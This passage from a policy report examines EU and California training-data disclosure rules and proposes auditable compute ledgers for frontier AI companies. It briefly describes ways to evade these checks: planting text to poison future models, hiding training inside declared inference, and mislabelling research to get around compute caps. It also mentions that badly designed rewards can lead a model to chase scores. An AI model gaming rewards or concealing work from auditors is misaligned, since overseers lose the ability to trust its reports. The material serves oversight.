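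For websites that the provider crawled itself, the summary must list the top 10 per cent of domain names, ranked by the amount of content taken. Small and medium-sized companies may list the top 5 per cent or 1,000 domains, whichever is fewer. The Commission encourages providers to tell the owners of unlisted sites, on request, whether they used content from those sites. The list excludes pages obtained through Common Crawl, which counts as a public dataset. A provider that gets most of its web text from Common Crawl can therefore meet the requirement without naming most of the sites it used.

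The form requires much less detail about licensed data. Providers must state only whether they have commercial licences and for which types of content, because the Commission reasons that the rights holders concerned already know about their own contracts. Providers must name other private datasets only if their use is publicly known.

For synthetic data, a provider must name any general-purpose models on the market that generated it and describe any others, including its own unreleased models. The provider doesn't have to disclose how many tokens were generated, so outsiders can't estimate the compute used to generate them, although the Commission counts some of that compute toward the 10^25 threshold. The form also excludes the use of models to "clean or enrich" data. It is unclear whether this exclusion covers rephrasing, and a developer could plausibly describe rephrased web pages as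 either synthetic or enriched data.

If a provider trains a released model further on new data, it must update the summary every six months, or sooner if the change is significant. The Commission can check whether the form is complete, but it will not check whether the provider used a particular work. It can fine a provider up to €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

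Providers of models released before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply, and may leave gaps if the information is lost or too burdensome to retrieve. Open Future's *A Step Forward, But Not Far Enough* warned that providers might present new models as updates to old ones to get the later deadline.

### California's AB 2013

California's AB 2013 took effect on 1 January 2026. It applies to generative AI systems made available to the public since January 2022, including existing systems that a company has substantially modified. Developers must post a "high-level summary" of the training datasets covering twelve categories, which Mondaq lists. Six of them are descriptive:

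- the sources or owners of the datasets
- how the datasets serve the system's purpose
- the number of data points, which may be a range
- the types of data points
- the period of collection
- the dates when the developer first used the datasets

The other six concern whether:

- copyright, trademark or patent law protects any of the data
- the developer bought or licensed the datasets
- they include personal information
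- they include aggregate consumer information
- the developer cleaned or modified them, and why
- the developer used synthetic data generation

The date of first use is valuable because a ledger needs it and the EU's form has no equivalent. The number of data points is less helpful because a data point could be a document, an image or a token, so figures from two developers may not be comparable. The statute also doesn't define how detailed a high-level summary must be.

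OpenAI and Anthropic published disclosures when the law took effect. According to Mondaq, the disclosures addressed all twelve categories, but neither company identified a specific dataset. Policymakers want such summaries to be as easy to digest as nutrition labels, according to *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (2026). These disclosures mostly give categories rather than the quantities found on a nutrition label.

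### The first EU summaries

Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz (2026), in *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models*, assessed the five EU summaries they could find in January 2026. They divided the form into 242 checks, such as whether the provider gives contact details, scored each as 0, 0.5 or 1, and weighted the important ones more heavily. They graded transparency by whether the information is clear, complete, consistent and correct, and usefulness by whether readers can easily obtain and understand it.

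| Model | Developer | Transparency | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apertus | Swiss AI Initiative | 92.9% (A) | 97.1% (A+) |
| Bielik v3 | SpeakLeash | 88.0% (B+) | 71.1% (C+) |
| Bria 3.2 | Bria AI | 87.0% (B+) | 94.7% (A) |
| SmolLM3 | Hugging Face | 82.5% (B+) | 86.0% (B+) |
| Phi-4 | Microsoft | 33.3% (D) | 24.5% (F) |

Only Phi-4 failed, and Microsoft may not have meant the document to be an EU summary. Blankvoort and colleagues included the document, called a data summary card, because its structure closely matched the form. Microsoft answered a question about public data by stating that it follows all relevant laws on personal information.

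The grades measure how well a developer filled in the form. The assessors had no access to the training data, so they couldn't test whether the answers were true. A high grade may also reflect how little the form requires. Bria AI, for example, scored 95 per cent for usefulness but didn't have to name any sources, because it reported training only on licensed data.

*How Big AI Developers are Skirting a Mandate for Training Data Transparency* (2026) reported that none of the leading developers had published a summary by March 2026. Open Future's *5 + 3 + 3 = 0 transparency* (2025) found that OpenAI and Google had included only very brief descriptions of training data in their model cards. Lack of resources is a poor explanation for the missing summaries, since small open-source teams had completed the form. The 2026 paper suggests that the companies were taking advantage of the year in which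 the duty applied but the Commission could not yet enforce it.

### What developers have published since August 2026

Most of the leading developers have published summaries now that the Commission can enforce the duty. The AI Accountability Lab at Trinity College Dublin, where Blankvoort and Pandit work, had found 39 summaries by 7 August. The lab's running list, *GPAI Training Transparency*, now has 80, with grades for 64 of them. The lab also lists 46 models that appear to need a summary but don't have one, including Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.6 Sol and several of Google's Gemini models.

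The large companies' grades are mediocre. The lab gave Google's Gemini 3 Pro a C+ for transparency and a C for usefulness. GPT-6 Astra got a C+ and a D+, xAI's Grok 4.5 got two Cs, and Claude Opus 5 and Meta's Muse Spark each got a C and a D+. All six models with an A or A+ for transparency come from smaller European developers.

AI Accountability Lab's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026) describes the most common gaps. Most providers said they used Common Crawl but did not specify which version, and none listed the specific websites they had crawled.

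Both gaps remain in OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026), dated 2 September. OpenAI ticked the highest band for text, images, audio and video. It named Common Crawl without a snapshot and described the crawled domains only by type, such as patent repositories and government sites. It gave the crawling period as about March 2013 to May 2026. OpenAI was founded in December 2015, so someone else presumably collected the earliest pages, but OpenAI doesn't say who. On the question of whether it had commercial licences, OpenAI added an "other" box to the form and ticked that instead of "yes" or "no". It named three of its own models that generated synthetic data: GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6.

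Anthropic's *Public Summary of Training Content Claude Opus 5* (2026) is less specific about synthetic data, listing kinds of model, such as large language models, where the form calls for model names. Anthropic also gave categories of site and endings such as .com and .org instead of the most relevant domains. It did disclose that some of the data came from physical texts it had acquired.

The Commission sent its first formal requests for information in late August, on 24 August according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* and on 29 August according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. Mondaq also reports that more than 30 companies received requests because they had not published summaries. That number may be too high, because Boursorama's *IA : après une série d'incidents, l'UE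 réclame des informations* (2026) reports a Commission count of more than 30 companies for safety and copyright requests together. In October a Commission spokesman declined to describe what companies had handed over, according to The New Indian Express' *EU vows AI rules will protect Europeans. Will they?*.

### Trade secrets, security and the case for disclosure

Developers object that detailed disclosure would reveal trade secrets. They spend heavily on choosing, cleaning and mixing data, and a competitor could use a detailed record to copy the result. By mid-January 2026, xAI had sued California's attorney general over AB 2013, arguing among other things that the law takes its trade secrets in violation of the US Constitution. The Commission partly accepts the objection, and its form doesn't require the exact mixture of sources.

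The objection is stronger for some fields than for others. The mixture, the filters and the number of passes reveal how a developer trains its models. Naming a Common Crawl snapshot reveals much less, because anyone can download the snapshot. Total token counts don't seem very sensitive either, since Meta and DeepSeek have published theirs. But both companies also released their models' parameters, and a company that keeps its models closed may have more to protect.

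Publication could also help attackers corrupt a future model. If they knew which sites a developer crawls and which filters it applies, they could plant text designed to pass the filters. This risk is a good reason to keep current filters confidential, but a weaker reason to withhold the dates and versions of data already collected.

Rights holders need to know what a model was trained on to enforce their rights. In *Like Company v Google*, a press publisher's case before the EU's Court of Justice, a Hungarian court asked, among other things, whether training a model on protected articles is lawful. *Opinion of Advocate General Szpunar* (2026) advised the Court not to answer the questions on training, partly because nothing supported the assumption that Google had trained its Gemini models on the publisher's articles. An Advocate General's opinion doesn't bind the Court, but it shows how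 a lack of records can stop a claim before a court rules on its merits. The European Federation of Journalists' *AI* (2025) criticises the EU's form for disclosing training data because it lacks the detail the federation had repeatedly called for.

Privacy authorities need to know whether developers collected personal data. Stephenson Harwood's *Neural Network* (2026) reports that the European Data Protection Board's draft guidelines of July 2026 confirm that EU data protection law applies to web scraping. Researchers want to know what text a model was trained on, for instance to check whether it included the questions in a test.

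These interests don't all require publication. A developer could publish sources, versions, dates and total token counts, and give the mixture, filters and passes to a regulator or auditor in confidence. The confidential details could go in the technical documentation that most providers must already keep for the authorities. The Commission is also considering broader changes to copyright law. Slaughter and May's *EU Consults On Copyright Landscape In The Age Of Generative AI* (2026) reports that its recent consultation covered record-keeping duties, independent audits and a presumption that a developer used protected content unless it proves otherwise. This presumption would give developers a strong reason to keep good records, which would be their best defence.

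### Calculating data used, reused and remaining

Compared with the record described earlier, both disclosures have large gaps.

| Field | EU public summary | AB 2013 |
|---|---|---|
| Source | Large public datasets and main crawled domains, but not licensors | Sources or owners, in summary |
| Date | Crawling period and latest collection date | Collection period and date of first use |
| Version | No separate field | Not required |
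| Licence | Whether commercial licences exist | Whether the developer bought or licensed the data |
| Token count | One of three bands, all sources combined | Number of data points, which may be a range |
| Filters | Opt-outs and illegal content only | Whether the developer cleaned the data, and why |
| Models | Models the summary covers | System the disclosure covers |
| Passes | Not required | Not required |
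| Licence end or deletion | Not required | Not required |

These disclosures are not enough to calculate how much data was used in training. At best, the EU summary gives a minimum. A developer that trained once on 11 trillion tokens would tick the same band as one that trained three times on 33 trillion, although the second processed nine times as many tokens.

Reuse of training data across models is just as hard to measure. OpenAI and Anthropic both name Common Crawl but don't say which snapshots they used, so a reader can't tell whether GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5 were trained on any of the same pages. The same is true of two models from one company.

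The disclosures contain even less about what data remains available to a developer, because they describe only the data used to train a model, not data the developer holds but has not used. They also don't show when a licence ends. The newspaper archive in the earlier example would appear in the EU summary only as a "yes" to the question about commercial licences, and that answer would stay the same after the licence expired and the developer deleted the files.

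Calculating how much data has been used and reused would require each dataset's entry to give the exact version, the number of distinct tokens, and the number of passes over it in training each model. Calculating how much unused data remains would also require a list of unused datasets, the filters applied to them, and the dates when licences end or the developer deletes files. An auditor would still need a way to check that the entries were true.

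## Keeping a running compute ledger

A compute ledger is easier to check for completeness than a data record, because its entries have to add up to the hours that the company's chips were available. A developer can leave a dataset out of a data record without changing any other entry, which makes the omission hard to detect.

A compute ledger is a dated record of how a company used its chip time, broken down by workload. The compute totals in EU and American law cover one model at a time and leave out most inference, abandoned experiments and idle chips. A company could report a correct total for every model it admits to training and still hide another model. In a ledger, the hidden model's GPU-hours would either be unaccounted for or be recorded under a false label.

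### From one project to a whole company

*Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (Brundage et al., 2020) recommended that at least one AI laboratory measure the computing power used by a single project in great detail and report whether others could do the same. Cloud companies already record who rented which chips and for how long, so that they can bill for them. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim et al., 2024) proposed that they also keep records for regulators and help verify what customers report. But a cloud company sees little of what its customers are working on, and a developer with its own data centres may have no supplier to keep the record.

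The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) lists the amount and allocation of compute among the things inspectors could verify now or soon.

In September 2026, Anthropic published some of its own figures in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. Compute allocation is one of three measures that the company wants the public to see. Anthropic called compute "among the most verifiable inputs" to AI research (quoted in Wheatley, 2026, *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development*).

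In one week in July, safety work took 6 per cent of the compute that Anthropic used for AI research and development (R&D), and 12 per cent of the R&D compute that AI agents directed, according to Infobae's *Anthropic propone tres mediciones para comprender el ritmo de desarrollo* (2026). Scripps News' *AI is now building its own successor* instead describes the 6 to 12 per cent as a share of all the company's computing resources. If a company uses two-thirds of its compute for R&D, 6 per cent of its R&D compute is only 4 per cent of the total. A ledger that gave GPU-hours as well as percentages would prevent this confusion.

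Two months later, *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* (Lifland, 2026) proposed that every frontier company regularly report how it divides its compute, and that outside auditors verify the reports. Lifland works at the AI Futures Project, a research group that studies how AI may develop. A week after his article, *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) presented a design for these disclosures. Dean and Larsen chose to publish quickly and are not very confident in any particular detail.

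### The November 2026 design

#### Logging each workload

The company first builds a database of all the compute it uses. Each entry gives the GPU-hours a workload used, the type of chip and the period. The other fields depend on the kind of workload.

| Field | R&D | External inference | Internal inference | Monitoring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| User | Owner of the job | Customer's access key or login | Access key | Owner of the job |
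| GPU-hours, chip type, time window | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Model running | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Data | Code and datasets | Tokens | Tokens | Tokens |
| Transcript | No | Yes, unless under zero data retention | Yes, unless under zero data retention | Yes, unless the input is under zero data retention |
| Whether outputs feed into training | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Links to other entries | Jobs and agents it started, and the agent that started it | None | R&D jobs it launched | Workloads it monitors |

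External inference means serving customers. Internal inference includes evaluations, the company's own coding agents, and the attempts a model generates during reinforcement learning. Monitoring means running models that check other workloads for problems such as misuse. Under zero data retention, a company agrees not to keep what a user sends or receives, so it has no transcript to log.

One R&D entry in Dean and Larsen's illustration records 96,000 GPU-hours on Nvidia GB200 chips, the name of a training script and a dataset called "web-mix-v9", but not the model that the job trained. The design omits the model because its purpose is to show how a company divides its compute between activities. But the EU and American thresholds apply to individual models. Two more fields, for the checkpoint that a job started from and the one it produced, would let an auditor trace every run behind a model.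 The auditor would still need each run's utilisation to convert its GPU-hours into FLOP.

A company needs a rule for dividing chip time between inference users, because one chip often serves many at once. Suppose a chip processes 9 million tokens for customers and 1 million for the company's own agents in an hour. Dividing the hour in proportion to tokens assigns 0.9 GPU-hours to external inference and 0.1 to internal. But generating a token usually takes more chip time than reading one, so this rule would understate the chip time used by those who ask for long outputs. The company should disclose whichever rule it chooses and apply it consistently.

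#### Converting and classifying

The company next converts all the hours to one unit, such as H100-equivalents. At the usual ratio of 2.5, the 96,000 hours on GB200 chips become 240,000 H100-equivalent hours. If research and customers use different types of chip, a change in the ratios will change their shares of the total even though no workload has moved.

AI classifiers and human reviewers then sort the workloads into "capabilities" and "non-capabilities". Dean and Larsen count a workload as capabilities compute if it makes models any more capable, even if it also makes them safer. The main examples are experiments to improve algorithms or data, generating and filtering data, training more capable models, and any internal inference that supports these activities. They concede that the category is hard to define precisely, but think the exact boundary matters little as long as a company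 can't use its internal "non-capabilities" compute in ways that greatly improve its models.

The company also estimates its idle time, which comes from spare chips kept to replace faulty ones, downtime, and new racks that have not started work. Chips reserved for a job can also sit idle while they wait for data. It seems best to charge those hours to the job, because no other workload could have used the chips.

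#### Publishing and auditing

Dean and Larsen suggest a public disclosure every two weeks. It would contain the shares of compute, the company's and auditor's methods, the chip-conversion ratios, an estimated error rate, and any discrepancies the auditor couldn't resolve. It would also describe perhaps 30 non-capabilities projects, which the company would pick at random in proportion to the compute they used. If projects that used a tenth of the compute in that category were mislabelled, there would be about a 96 per cent chance that the sample included at least one of them. Readers would still have to recognise from the description that the project was mislabelled.

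The disclosure should also give total GPU-hours, which are not on Dean and Larsen's list. A company could cut its capabilities share from 66 to 15 per cent, but if its inventory grew 2.6-fold a year, in about a year and a half it would again be using as many GPU-hours on capabilities as before the cut.

A third-party auditor then verifies the disclosure. Dean and Larsen want companies to publish it at first in the safety framework that California's SB 53 requires, and later in financial reports or under regulation with real penalties for false statements. They expect this liability to make chief executives and boards check the figures for themselves.

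### The accounts for one fortnight

Suppose a company has 100,000 H100-equivalents throughout a fortnight. The time available is

100,000 × 24 hours × 14 days = 33.6 million GPU-hours

The table applies Dean and Larsen's illustrative shares to that total.

| Category | Share | GPU-hours | Kind of entry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capabilities research | 64% | 21,504,000 | R&D and internal inference |
| Serving customers | 19% | 6,384,000 | External inference |
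| Serving customers, with outputs that feed training | 2% | 672,000 | External inference |
| Safeguards | 4% | 1,344,000 | Monitoring |
| Other research | 4% | 1,344,000 | R&D and internal inference |
| Idle | 7% | 2,352,000 | Estimated |
| **Total** | **100%** | **33,600,000** | |

The ledger entries have to add up to the GPU-hours available from the inventory, which change if chips arrive or fail during the fortnight. For example, putting another 5,000 H100-equivalents into use at the start of the second week would add 840,000 GPU-hours and raise the required total to 34.44 million.

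Dean and Larsen's own example shows how such a check can catch a mistake. In the caption to their chart, they describe the 2 per cent as part of the 19 per cent. The shares would then add up to only 98 per cent, leaving 672,000 GPU-hours missing, equal to 2,000 H100s running for the whole fortnight. The 2 per cent must therefore be separate, so serving customers takes 21 per cent in all. Dean and Larsen add the 2 per cent to capabilities research to get their capabilities share of 66 per cent.

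If the company calculates idle time by subtracting its logged hours from the inventory, the accounts will always balance and any job missing from the log will appear as idle time, so a balanced total proves little. The company should estimate idle time separately, from maintenance records, job schedules or electricity use, and then check whether the total matches. In this example the idle chips could do about 2.9 × 10^24 FLOP a fortnight at 35 per cent utilisation in 16-bit arithmetic. If they were secretly used to train a model, the model would pass the EU's higher threshold in about seven weeks.

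### Workloads that are hard to classify

#### Research that serves both safety and capability

In *How to pace the US frontier*, the AI Futures Project predicts that most research will probably mix safety and capabilities, and that a regulator will struggle to separate them because the company knows much more about the work.

Dean and Larsen count all mixed work as capabilities research. This is a cautious rule if the aim is to limit capabilities research, but it makes the "other research" share a poor measure of how much safety work a company does. Anthropic's 6 per cent may follow a different rule, since it covers alignment, interpretability and evaluation. In the example above, other research also takes about 6 per cent of R&D compute (4 of 68 percentage points), but the two figures would be comparable only if both companies sorted mixed projects the same way.

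The AI Futures Project suggested a way to avoid distinguishing safety research from capabilities research. A company would reserve some compute for "transparent" research and publish the results and most of the code. It could do capabilities research there, but it would pay for all the compute and share the benefits with its competitors. An auditor would only have to check that the company had published the work. However, the company might keep its best models and methods out of these experiments to avoid revealing them, which could make the safety research less relevant. The group would therefore start with a minimum of about 5 per cent of compute, low enough to do little harm even if all of it went to capabilities research, and raise it to perhaps 25 per cent if the arrangement worked.

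#### Customer outputs that later become training data

When a model answers a customer, the company may not know whether it will later train on the conversation. The company can log this use only once it happens, perhaps months after publishing that fortnight's shares. If the company in the example later trained on a quarter of the conversations it had listed as ordinary customer service, about 1.6 million GPU-hours would move to capabilities, raising the capabilities share from 66 to about 71 per cent. An accountant would add a dated correction and leave the original entry in place, so a reader could see both what the company believed at the time and what it did later.

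The AI Futures Project suggests that companies under a compute rule agree not to train on customer data at all. They would lose a useful source of data, but a ban would be simpler to check, because any training job that used customer transcripts would be a violation, whatever its size.

#### Rented and outside compute

The ledger covers the chips a company uses, whoever owns them. When a company rents out chips, its ledger should list them as a transfer and the renter's ledger should list the work they ran, so the hours in the two ledgers should match. When a cloud company runs a developer's model for its own customers, the two companies have to agree on which one logs the work. Otherwise, it may appear in both ledgers or in neither.

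Work that a developer buys from another company is harder to track. The AI Futures Project describes a developer that has an outside firm generate synthetic data, or run reinforcement learning attempts, and send back the graded results. Because this work runs on chips the developer doesn't control, its ledger could be complete and still omit it. Dean and Larsen think a company could leave out such work without anyone deliberately lying, and recommend that each disclosure explicitly state that the company has not done so. The AI Futures Project proposes that companies agree not to buy AI-generated data.

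The user field may also not identify who is ultimately renting the compute. This matters under the US export rule of November 2026 for data centres abroad that give Chinese companies access to more than the equivalent of about 760 H100s. According to ChinaTalk's *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead*, the rule also counts intermediaries that knowingly serve such companies, and treats a data centre that won't answer questions about its customers as potentially in violation. A cloud company's ledger therefore needs to record the customer's ultimate owner as well as an access key.

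#### Agents that start other jobs

A coding agent uses inference to decide what to do, and may then start experiments that take far more compute. Suppose an agent uses 40 GPU-hours and launches twelve experiments that take 6,000 in total. The ledger should contain thirteen entries that add up to 6,040 GPU-hours. If the agent's entry also included the hours of the jobs it launched, those hours would be counted twice and the total would be 12,040.

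Dean and Larsen's design links the entries in both directions, so an auditor can follow an experiment back to the agent that started it. The links also help with classification. Forty hours of an agent writing code could serve any purpose, but if the code launched a training run for a more capable model, those hours belong under capabilities as well. However, if each job inherits the label of the agent that launched it, one mislabelled agent can put thousands of GPU-hours in the wrong category.

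People could not review all these entries. According to Infobae, Anthropic examined more than 30,000 research and engineering agents running at once. If each started only one job a day, the company would have more than 420,000 new entries every fortnight. Any company at that scale will have to rely mainly on AI to classify its work, with people checking a sample.

### Why proposals to slow AI development need a ledger

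In July 2026, more than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies signed a letter asking the US government to support international work on ways to "pace", or deliberately slow, the development of AI by AI. Proposals since then include limits on research compute, delays before a company uses a new model internally, and required safeguards. Lifland argues that nearly all of them would need verified records of compute allocation, unless governments shut the chips down. He has medium confidence in this argument.

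He argues that a company could do whatever a rule prohibits on chips that nobody effectively monitors. An auditor must therefore verify that the chips in view are doing what the company claims and that no others are hidden. This applies even to rules that don't mention compute. If a rule requires certain safeguards, for example, regulators need some way to stop a company that hasn't adopted them, such as suspending its large training runs. To enforce the suspension, they have to know that none of the company's data centres is carrying out such a run.

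The table matches some of these proposals to the parts of the ledger that an auditor would need.

| Proposal | What the auditor would look for |
|---|---|
| Cap on capabilities research, such as 15% of compute | The classification of every workload, and the total |
| Minimum share for serving customers, such as 70% | External inference, and whether its outputs feed training |
| Delay before internal use of a new model | The model and dates in internal inference entries, and the jobs they launched |
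| Approval before large training runs | Large R&D jobs, and any unexplained gap in the total |
| Mandatory monitoring of AI agents | Agents' workloads that no monitoring entry links to |

Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* reports that Anthropic has already adopted a 14-day delay between training a model that advances the frontier and using it for research that aims to make future models more capable. Chief executive Dario Amodei also wants Congress to impose a delay of 60 to 90 days on every frontier developer. With a ledger, an auditor could search those 14 days for internal inference on the new model and see which jobs the model launched. As Lifland points out, the auditor would also have to check that the company wasn't getting the same help from its own public service or from another company's model.

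Lifland also argues against recording only large training runs. If a rule delayed those runs but left other research alone, companies would keep finding better algorithms without yet using them in a frontier model. He calls this build-up a "software overhang". Progress could jump when regulators approved the next run, and rivals might steal the unused algorithms in the meantime. A regulator that wanted to slow the research as well would need a record of the experiments.

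The argument for keeping records is persuasive, but some proposals need much more detailed records than others. A training run of 10^26 FLOP over 90 days needs about 37,000 H100-equivalents, or 37 per cent of the example company's chips. An auditor could probably find such a run in a rough ledger with no labels for smaller jobs. A 15 per cent cap on capabilities research requires a much more detailed ledger, because the auditor has to know what thousands of small experiments were for. The argument also doesn't depend on publishing the records. Lifland considers public disclosure desirable but less necessary than verification.

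Dean and Larsen favour a cap on capabilities compute. Their second illustration cuts its share from 66 to 20 per cent, raises the share for serving customers to 51 per cent, and gives safeguards and other research 11 per cent each. They roughly estimate that a stricter cap of 15 per cent, starting in January 2027, would delay an "intelligence explosion", in which AI rapidly improves itself, by a year. That estimate depends on uncertain assumptions about how research compute turns into progress. Even if the estimate is badly wrong, the ledger would be useful because it could show whether a company had kept to the cap.

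### Cost and secrecy

Keeping a compute ledger is much less disruptive than slowing AI development. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a US think tank, warns that slowing AI could delay economic growth and new cures for diseases. It prefers to wait for evidence that automated research has crossed a dangerous threshold, and then encourage companies to move resources from the riskiest activities to applications and safety. A company could log its compute for years without reallocating any of it. The records would also help with IFP's approach by showing which activities the company was moving resources away from.

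The direct costs are for software, staff and auditors. Cloud companies and large developers already schedule jobs and track chip use, so much of the raw data should exist. It is less clear who would pay the auditors. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, raises this problem about AI evaluators generally and thinks outside evaluation needs "a viable business model" (*AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight*, a CNBC story reprinted by Formosa Deportiva). An auditor who depends on one developer's fees may be reluctant to report that the developer's figures are wrong.

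RBC-Ukraine's *Контроль замість безпеки* (2026), citing Reuters, reports that Anthropic and OpenAI fear outside evaluators could pass technology to competitors. Anthropic reserves the right to comment on and approve new evaluators' reports, although the evaluators choose their own methods and conclusions. OpenAI says it usually removes confidential information but doesn't demand full control of the text.

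Between August and October 2026, METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, examined Anthropic's research with access to internal data, including data on training compute. According to *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*, uncutnews.ch's German reprint of METR's report, METR could publish its overall conclusions about risk freely, but Anthropic removed much of the evidence that METR considered most informative. METR acknowledges that the public must therefore rely on its judgement more than is ideal.

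Dean and Larsen's public disclosure would reveal far less than METR saw. Half a dozen percentages would not reveal algorithms, but rivals could learn from a fortnightly report that a company had just moved a large block of chips from customers to research. Delaying publication would reduce that problem. The project descriptions are more sensitive, and the company could share the full log, with its code, datasets and transcripts, only with the auditor.

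Some companies have accepted drawbacks of this kind. When OpenAI published its models' prediction error after pre-training, chief scientist Jakub Pachocki conceded that this gave competitors a clearer picture of the company's position. Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, quotes his view that the urgency of shared safety measures outweighed that concern.

In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist, Khan and colleagues also think the commercial and geopolitical risks of publishing general information about AI research are manageable. But they oppose a legal duty to publish it, and would reserve such duties for information about risk management. Dean and Larsen want legal liability as soon as possible. The EU's training-data summaries give some support to a legal duty, since most leading developers published theirs only once the European Commission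 could fine them.

### Fuzzy categories and the temptation to fit them

Tech Trenches criticises Anthropic's 14-day delay because it exempts safety work and lets the company decide what counts as safety work. The same objection applies to any ledger in which a developer labels its own jobs. An auditor can review the labels, but will often have to judge what a piece of research was for or what it might lead to. IFP leaves open which research activities to slow, but would cover only those likely to pose severe risks. That would make the restricted category much smaller than Dean and Larsen's, so the same two weeks of work would produce very different figures under the two definitions.

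Once a rule attaches consequences to a category, companies also have a reason to change the work itself. Under a 15 per cent cap, every percentage point of compute that the example company moved out of the capabilities category would free 336,000 GPU-hours a fortnight for more capabilities research. Without lying, managers could favour projects that look like safety research but also improve the company's models, or buy results from outside firms. Dean and Larsen identify misclassified research and outside compute as the two areas where companies are most likely to get around a cap without explicit deception.

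A limit on one kind of training can shift work to another. OpenAI had proposed that developers agree on limits based on their models' prediction error after pre-training. Anthropic's chief science officer, Kaplan (2026), points out in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that this measure doesn't depend on reinforcement learning. According to ITHome's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*, he warns that developers could game the measure, and that a limit on pre-training alone might push them towards more reinforcement learning, where badly designed rewards can teach a model to chase scores. Developers couldn't avoid a cap on total capabilities compute this way, because it would count both kinds of training. It would still encourage them to move work into any category it left out.

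A broad category can also discourage useful work. *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (2025) warns that accounting rules can discourage developers from reducing risks. Under Dean and Larsen's definition, a safety project that also makes models slightly more capable uses up part of the capabilities allowance. A company at its cap would have to give up other capabilities research to make room for that project, and might drop the project instead. A separate line in the ledger for mixed research would at least show how much compute such projects use. A regulator could then count that compute in full, in part or not at all, without asking the company to reclassify every job.

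## Auditing the ledger

An auditor of a compute ledger must check whether the declared entries are correct and whether any entries have been left out. In their study for the JRC, Erben and colleagues treat these as separate problems and review the checks available for each.

### Checking the declared entries

#### Two estimates and an electricity meter

The easiest check is to compare a developer's parameter-based and hardware-based estimates. Erben and colleagues would treat a gap of more than tenfold as evidence that the company has broken the reporting rules. Estimates made in good faith can differ by a factor of two, so a threefold gap is a reason to ask for the inputs but only weak evidence of a violation. The European Commission can already request those inputs, so it could start making this comparison now. However, the developer supplies all the figures, and Erben and colleagues concede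 that the check would not detect fraud.

Electricity use gives a third estimate, and the auditor can get the data from the utility instead of the developer. Suppose a developer declares 30.84 million GPU-hours, the figure Meta gave for Llama 3.1, and the site's meter recorded 32 gigawatt-hours over the same period. If each chip draws 700 watts and the rest of the site adds 30 to 60 per cent to that, the electricity would supply between 28.6 and 35.2 million GPU-hours. The declared figure is within this range, but the developer could also have used another 4.3 million GPU-hours without declaring them, enough for about 6 × 10^24 FLOP at 40 per cent utilisation. A separate meter for the cluster would narrow the range.

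The AI Act also requires developers to document a model's known or estimated energy consumption. That figure is useful for checking reported GPU-hours only if it comes from a meter, because comparing GPU-hours with an energy figure calculated from them is circular.

Researchers are also trying to take electrical measurements from the chips themselves. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) concerns the current a chip draws, and cites recordings from Nvidia H200 chips in which some training is hidden within work declared as serving customers.

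#### Cloud records

When a developer rents its chips, the cloud company has its own records. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) concludes that cloud companies could probably tell what type of workload a customer ran and how much compute it took, mostly from data they already collect. For example, renting tens of thousands of chips on a fast shared network for weeks suggests a large training run. The same data can't show what text the customer trained on or whether it ran a particular safety test, which would require access to the customer's code and data.

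*Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) describes how an audit of these records would work. The cloud company matches its allocation logs and bills for the period to each customer, then applies the hardware-based formula. Billing records give the number of chips and the hours, but not necessarily the utilisation. For a customer that rented 16,384 H100s for 90 days, the 20 to 60 per cent utilisation range gives between 2.5 × 10^25 and 7.6 × 10^25 FLOP. If the customer used the chips for a single training run, this estimate is precise enough to place the model above the EU's higher threshold and below the American one. If it used them for several projects, the total is only an upper limit for any one model.

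Erben and colleagues list several other limits. The records are less valuable when the cloud company and the developer are closely tied or part of the same company, as at Google. A developer can also spread its work over several suppliers. About 75 per cent of data centres are outside Europe, so the EU would need either the cooperation of other governments or a way to enforce its law abroad. Erben and colleagues suggest starting with a voluntary scheme, in which developers ask their cloud companies for records to support their own reports.

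#### Sampled workloads

None of these checks can show whether a job labelled "safety evaluation" was one. For that, the auditor has to open some of the entries and compare them with the code, the job schedule and the outputs. If a fraction *f* of the compute has a false label and the auditor draws *k* entries at random in proportion to their GPU-hours, the chance of drawing at least one false entry is

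1 − (1 − f)^k

A sample of 30 entries would probably include a false one if a tenth of the compute were mislabelled, but the chance would be only 26 per cent if a hundredth were. Raising that chance to 95 per cent would take a sample of about 300 entries.

### Proving that a run happened as declared

For training runs, an auditor can go further and repeat part of the computation. Researchers call the general idea proof of learning, and the procedure has four steps:

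1. Before training, the developer gives the auditor hashes of the dataset, the code and the starting parameters. Hashes work like the checksums in a data record, so the developer can't change the files later without the auditor noticing.
2. During training, the developer saves checkpoints at regular intervals and hands over their hashes.
3. Once the auditor has the hashes, a random draw selects a few segments of the run, each lying between two checkpoints.
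4. The auditor loads the checkpoint at the start of each selected segment, trains on the declared data, and compares the result with the checkpoint at the end.

*SciCheck* (2026) follows this pattern. Its random draw uses a number that doesn't exist until after the developer has committed, such as the hash of the next block in a blockchain, so the developer can't know which segments to prepare. The developer then keeps the selected segments and deletes the rest.

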